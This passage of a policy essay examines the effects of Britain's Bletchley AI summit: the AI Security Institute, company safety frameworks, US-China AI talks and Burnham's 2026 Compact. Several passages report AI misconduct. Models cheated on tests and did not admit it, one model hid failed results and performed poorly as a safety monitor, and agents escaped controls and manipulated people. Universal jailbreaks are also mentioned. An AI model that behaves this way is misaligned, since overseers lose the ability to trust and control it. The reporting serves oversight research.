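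Fear of frontier models clearly did feed into rivalry in one case. In its last days in office, the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, reusing the general threshold above which Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report to the government. Trump's officials dropped the rule in May 2025. This is an example of safety policy turning into competition, but Biden had set the threshold two days before the Bletchley summit began.

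### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that AISI would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI" and grow the economy, and at the same time announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

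Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and it mostly didn't. The main cut was to its work on bias, as the institute would now "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It kept testing AI systems for weapons-related and hacking skills, and kept testing their safeguards. It also kept working on loss of control, although Kyle gave this little prominence. In July 2025 AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with Canada's safety institute among its partners. It also kept some of its work on society, such as studying how well chatbots can change people's political opinions.

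The timing, just after Vance's visit to Paris, suggests that Kyle wanted to please Washington, though he didn't say so. It was also strange to rule out work on freedom of speech unless somebody had accused the institute of threatening it, as Senator Ted Cruz had nearly done three months earlier.

There is some evidence that the new name protected AISI's work. AISI kept its staff and most of its programme through the year when the word "safety" was most out of favour. In a technology agreement in September 2025, Britain and the United States promised closer work between AISI and CAISI, its renamed American counterpart. Washington paused the agreement that December over unrelated trade disputes. But CAISI also survived, without "security" in its name. Both governments wanted to know what the models could do, and that may explain why both institutes survived.

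The label also has a drawback. Political scientists call it a *security dilemma* when one state's precautions look like threats to another, which then takes precautions of its own. A government that regards a model as something like a weapon also has reason to keep the details secret. Allies often share secrets, so a security institute might get on better with the Americans than a safety institute would. Yet even Britain lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026 after the White House intervened, and less trusted countries can expect much less access.

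The new name is not to blame for this, and Britain is not mainly to blame either, because Trump had put the National Security Agency at the centre of American testing. But the British government had treated frontier AI as partly a security matter from the beginning. It gave security officials seats on the taskforce's board and left China out of the summit's testing agreement. Meyer quotes deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden as saying before the summit that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions for "like-minded countries".

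### China at the summits

Sunak's decision to invite China was controversial in his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, but he refused. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who told the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. China signed the declaration alongside the United States. Meyer notes that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate statement in which they asked for stricter measures and spoke of an "existential risk to humanity", so the British warnings about AI evidently didn't put them off.

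China's later record is uneven. Its officials joined the ministers' session in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministerial statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI made the same safety commitments as OpenAI and Google. In Paris, China signed the final statement, while Britain and the United States refused. In Delhi in 2026, both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. Signing these statements required little of China, and in Paris it was an easy way to look more cooperative than the Americans.

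The direct talks are more informative. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to have their officials discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI in 2025, as Kraus reports, so AISI's move towards security had not prevented such talks either. It is hard to say how much Bletchley contributed to these talks. Biden and Xi had many other reasons to talk, but their governments had just agreed on a text about AI's dangers.

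If the framing had sharpened the rivalry with China, Chinese officials should have complained about it. In his October 2023 initiative, Xi instead objected to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, which sounds much more like a reference to chip controls than to Sunak's warnings. His objection could also apply to the closed session on testing, and the British approach deserves some blame for that session.

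### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

In November 2026 the leaders of the two largest AI powers took opposite positions at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" or SI, called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that the press pool heard "robust" instead of "globalist", so his exact words are in some doubt. The difference matters a little, because opposition to "robust" regulation would include strict rules at home, while "globalist" rules are those that foreigners help to write.

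Xi asked for the U.S. and China to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The account includes no specific mechanism. But Xi also told the same gathering that AI was an engine of growth and urged its members to adopt it in industry.

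The disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggest. Two months earlier, the US and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced this the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

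Competition continued meanwhile. On the Monday before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. This is the awkward case for the formula, because danger becomes a reason to race. But he was talking about actual attacks in 2026, and he didn't need arguments from 2023 to want to stay ahead of China.

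Each leader's position also serves his country's interests. The United States is ahead, so global rules would mostly restrain American companies. China is short of advanced chips, so it has less to lose from rules that slow the country in the lead. These interests already existed in October 2022, and they will be the main obstacle to the international compact Andy Burnham has proposed.

The chip controls, China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and the shock when DeepSeek caught up would all have happened without the Bletchley summit. A summit about jobs and bias would not have changed that, though it might have made it slightly easier to include China throughout. The alternative most likely to have sharpened the rivalry was a summit about national security alone, because Sunak could hardly have asked a Chinese vice-minister to spend two days discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons with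 British intelligence officials. Focusing on dangers that everyone shared, including loss of control, gave him a reason for inviting China that his own party could not quite dismiss.

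## What did the framing achieve, and would that have happened anyway?

Other causes explain most of the harm that critics blame on Bletchley. The benefits need the same scrutiny, because the summit's supporters also tend to credit it with any good that followed. They can point to AISI, an international scientific report, safety promises from AI companies, and testing institutes in other countries. They gained another argument in November 2026, when AISI warned the prime minister that AI might advance beyond human control and he promised to put the problem at the top of the G20's agenda.

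### What AISI costs and what it has found

Britain spends about eight times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies about $80 million for AISI, close to the £66 million a year that AISI has reported. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two governments, because American security agencies now test models too. Burnham's ministers have also announced another £500 million, but the Prime Minister's Office says this covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing, and it gives no separate figure for AISI.

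AISI published its main results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, after two years of tests on more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about 10% of the time. By late 2025 they did so about half the time, and one model had completed tasks that usually require ten years of human experience. Models also gave better advice than human experts on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. For every system they examined, the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, but finding one took hours instead of minutes with the best-protected models.

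AISI also estimated the length of cyber task a model could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year ($2^{12/8}$), while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3 ($2^{12/5}$).

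Two more recent findings concern how reliable safeguards and tests are. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A safeguard on a closed model therefore gives about half a year of protection before attackers can get similar skills elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

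Some of this work has changed products. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI said it had fixed weaknesses that AISI had found in its protections against biological misuse. These are the clearest cases in which work that began in 2023 made a model safer. Their value is hard to judge because nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same weaknesses first.

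AISI did not depend on the summit, because Sunak had set up and funded the taskforce months earlier. The focus on severe risk was necessary, because ministers first described the taskforce partly as a way to build British AI, and without that focus it could easily have become an industrial programme with a small safety team. Private testers such as METR would have done some of the same work, but with less access to classified knowledge about weapons. If Britain had held a summit with a wider agenda, AISI would probably still exist, with more of its staff working on bias and jobs.

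### A shared account of the science

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. The second edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the United States declined to back this edition.

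The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with different policies to support it. The 2026 edition warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than before. It also recorded that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons.

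It is hard to name a decision that the report changed. The French organisers gave it little attention in Paris, and no government has to respond to it. Its effect is probably to give officials in many countries the same starting point and to make it harder for a minister to claim that experts have not looked at a problem.

Somebody would probably have produced such a report eventually. France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, which never published a comparable assessment. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in August 2025, based on an idea that a UN advisory body had developed separately from Bletchley. Without the British summit, governments might therefore have waited until 2026 or 2027 for a shared assessment, and it would have covered many more subjects in less depth. Bletchley brought the assessment forward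 by two or three years, which is a long time in a field where important capabilities can double in months.

### The promises from Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company was to define the threshold at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and explain how it would monitor the risk and keep it below that threshold. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them.

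By the end of 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the 16 original signatories and a few companies that joined later.

| When they published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Bletchley | Anthropic (September 2023) |
| Between Bletchley and Seoul | OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024, days before the summit) |
| Between Seoul and the end of the Paris summit | Naver (June 2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and, in draft, xAI (February 2025) |
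| Not on METR's list at the end of 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Six companies published in the days before the deadline, which is good evidence that the deadline worked. It is hard to think of another reason why Amazon, Meta and the Abu Dhabi company G42 all finished such a document in the same fortnight.

However, Seoul had the least influence on the frameworks that have mattered most. Anthropic published its policy six weeks before Bletchley, drawing on ideas from ARC Evals (now METR). In May 2025 it used the policy to justify stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI applied its own framework in a similar way that July. Britain may have led OpenAI to act sooner, since ministers had asked the leading companies to publish their safety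 policies before Bletchley. But both companies already employed people who wanted such rules.

Companies have also loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. OpenAI's framework did not prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face that summer. The frameworks' lasting value may be that they gave legislators something concrete to require, as California did in 2025. But Californian legislators were already working on a similar duty in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so that requirement too might have happened without the summits.

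### Did other governments copy the British model?

Japan announced a safety institute in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States, and opened it the following February. Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of institutes in San Francisco. Its members have since run joint exercises, many of them about methods, such as how to get comparable results when testing the same model in several languages. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator.

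The dates and the shared name suggest copying but don't prove it. Several governments were looking for ways to test AI in 2023, and names are easy to borrow. The best evidence would be a planning paper in which officials in Tokyo or Ottawa gave AISI as their reason for setting up an institute. Without one, we can look for features that two governments would be unlikely to invent separately. AISI has at least two. It is a state body without regulatory powers that tests commercial models before release, and it has enough researchers to do the tests itself.

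By that standard, the name has spread much further than the British model. Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre, and France's institute coordinates agencies and laboratories that the state already had. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so it would exist whatever Britain had done. Only the United States seems to test unreleased frontier models as regularly as Britain, and American officials had reportedly planned their institute before Sunak announced his. The stronger sign of British influence there is the White House's 2026 plan, which Semafor described as modelled on Britain's approach.

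AISI also influenced other testers through its software. It released its testing program, Inspect, for anyone to use in May 2024. METR and other testers adopted it, so they clearly didn't develop the same tool independently. This kind of influence depends on the quality of AISI's work, and probably very little on what Sunak said about extinction.

The table below gives rough estimates of the chance that something comparable would exist by the end of 2026 in two of the alternative histories. These are guesses based on the evidence above, and a reasonable person could put any of them 20 percentage points higher or lower.

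| Benefit | If Britain had held a summit with a wider agenda | If Britain had held no summit but kept the taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| A British body that tests unreleased models | 90% | 80% |
| A regular international report on the science of AI safety | 80% | 40% |
| Published frameworks at ten or more leading companies | 70% | 55% |
| A working network of national testing institutes | 65% | 30% |

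The summit mattered most for the joint international report and the international network, since governments rarely commission or join such projects without an occasion. A summit with a wider agenda would have provided that occasion nearly as well. The narrow focus mainly affected what the report and the institutes worked on, which is a benefit to anyone who thinks severe risks needed the attention.

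### The letter of 29 November

In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. The next day AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter.

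*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) focuses mainly on companies that use AI to build their next models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the letter's figures. Anthropic had said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

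They then said this could go wrong because there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows those techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up just as people become less able to check it.

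AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show why checking is a problem. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and a monitor that misses half the violations is a weak safeguard. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so it may behave differently when it thinks it is unobserved.

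Three years after the 2023 discussion paper called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical, the government's own testers described it as a possible result of what companies were already doing. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They did not predict extinction or give a date.

### What Burnham told Parliament

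Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, on Monday 30 November, and published it that afternoon. He was answering Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had listed ten gaps in British AI policy two weeks earlier. Burnham said that AI-assisted attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. He asked MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", and he set out four principles, which Byrne published in his transcript:

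1. Control: people can tell when AI is going wrong at any level and step in.
2. Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification: outside experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside their laboratories.
4. AI for good: developers concentrate on benefits such as medicine, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

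He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis when he hosts its leaders in November 2027. He also promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI and called it "a global asset that is really helping us in this particular moment". This is useful evidence, because a Labour prime minister gains little by praising a Conservative one. Burnham also sounded a good deal like Sunak, saying he did not want to alarm anybody and briefly mentioning what AI could do for health research and productivity.

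The four principles cover some of the gaps Byrne's committee had found, including independent checks and incident reports. They don't include a power to stop a release, and Burnham did not say what would happen to a company or country that ignored them. Byrne asked him how far the companies would follow them, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories, including at Anthropic, had told him somebody needed to intervene.

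### The first reactions

By 5 December, when the Compact was five days old, no other large government seems to have committed to it, and the G20 leaders had not yet met in Miami. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December AI minister Kanishka Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack took their bank offline. The advice shows that ministers took the threat seriously, but it falls far short of a treaty.

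That week Politico published a sceptical analysis, which the Greek news site Enikos (2026) summarised. Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Britain last chaired the G20 and Brown rallied rich countries behind tighter financial rules. To do that he must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements in his own cabinet. He admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. Some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful in their WhatsApp groups when he said it was unbelievable how much AI's importance had grown in his four months in office.

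The United States is the largest obstacle. ABC News reported that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and his officials were already asking G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The comparison with Brown is not encouraging, because in 2009 the American government also wanted tighter rules. Burnham seems aware of this. He has borrowed Trump's word "guardrails", and his first request is for technical standards, which a government can accept without giving anyone power over its companies.

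### Did Bletchley bring safety back, or did the incidents?

The sceptic's case begins with the letter, because a warning does not reduce a risk. If the directors of the world's best-known testing institute say after three years that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, then testing has done much more to identify the danger than to reduce it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not claim the powers to do more. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that October, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would help industry develop good practice. The scientific report is not binding either, and a company can rewrite its own framework.

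Timing also favours the sceptic, because AISI existed throughout 2025 and 2026, while the incidents of 2026 were new. AISI published its finding about fast-improving hacking skills in December 2025, and ministers kept delaying a law. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, list the incidents that followed: Mythos in the spring, agents that began escaping OpenAI's controls in May, the attacks on other companies in July, and a similar case in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people. They want AI development to stop, so they have reason to dwell on such events, but the events did happen. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also began with incidents when it explained why people had lost trust in AI.

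Other leaders also came back to the subject. In September a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) replied in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* that governments had to press the companies at once. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham said that month that warnings from people who understood AI had made him think again. He did not mention the 2023 summit in the remarks she reports, but he did name AISI's expertise as a reason Britain could act as an "honest broker" between the EU, the United States and China.

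Comparison with the United States suggests that the early framing helped direct the British government's attention to loss of control. Both governments saw the same incidents and moved towards testing in 2026, but Trump's order deals only with hacking, while Burnham made loss of control his main subject. Party politics explains part of the difference, since many of Trump's allies regard fear of runaway AI as a left-wing cause. But Burnham also had a team of civil servants who had studied loss of control since 2023 and could show him test results that did not come from companies with a commercial interest. Without them, he would probably still have made a speech after the attack on the DWP, but he would have had much less to say about AI that builds AI, and no institute ready to draft standards within two weeks.

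AISI's founders set it up to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI, a more modest aim than making AI safe. By that measure it has partly succeeded. It tracked the growth of AI models' hacking skills for two years before Mythos, and it warned about self-improving AI while the outcome was still uncertain. Yet in November Burnham's office said frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Either the institute was surprised too, or it had been telling ministers for some time and they had not listened.
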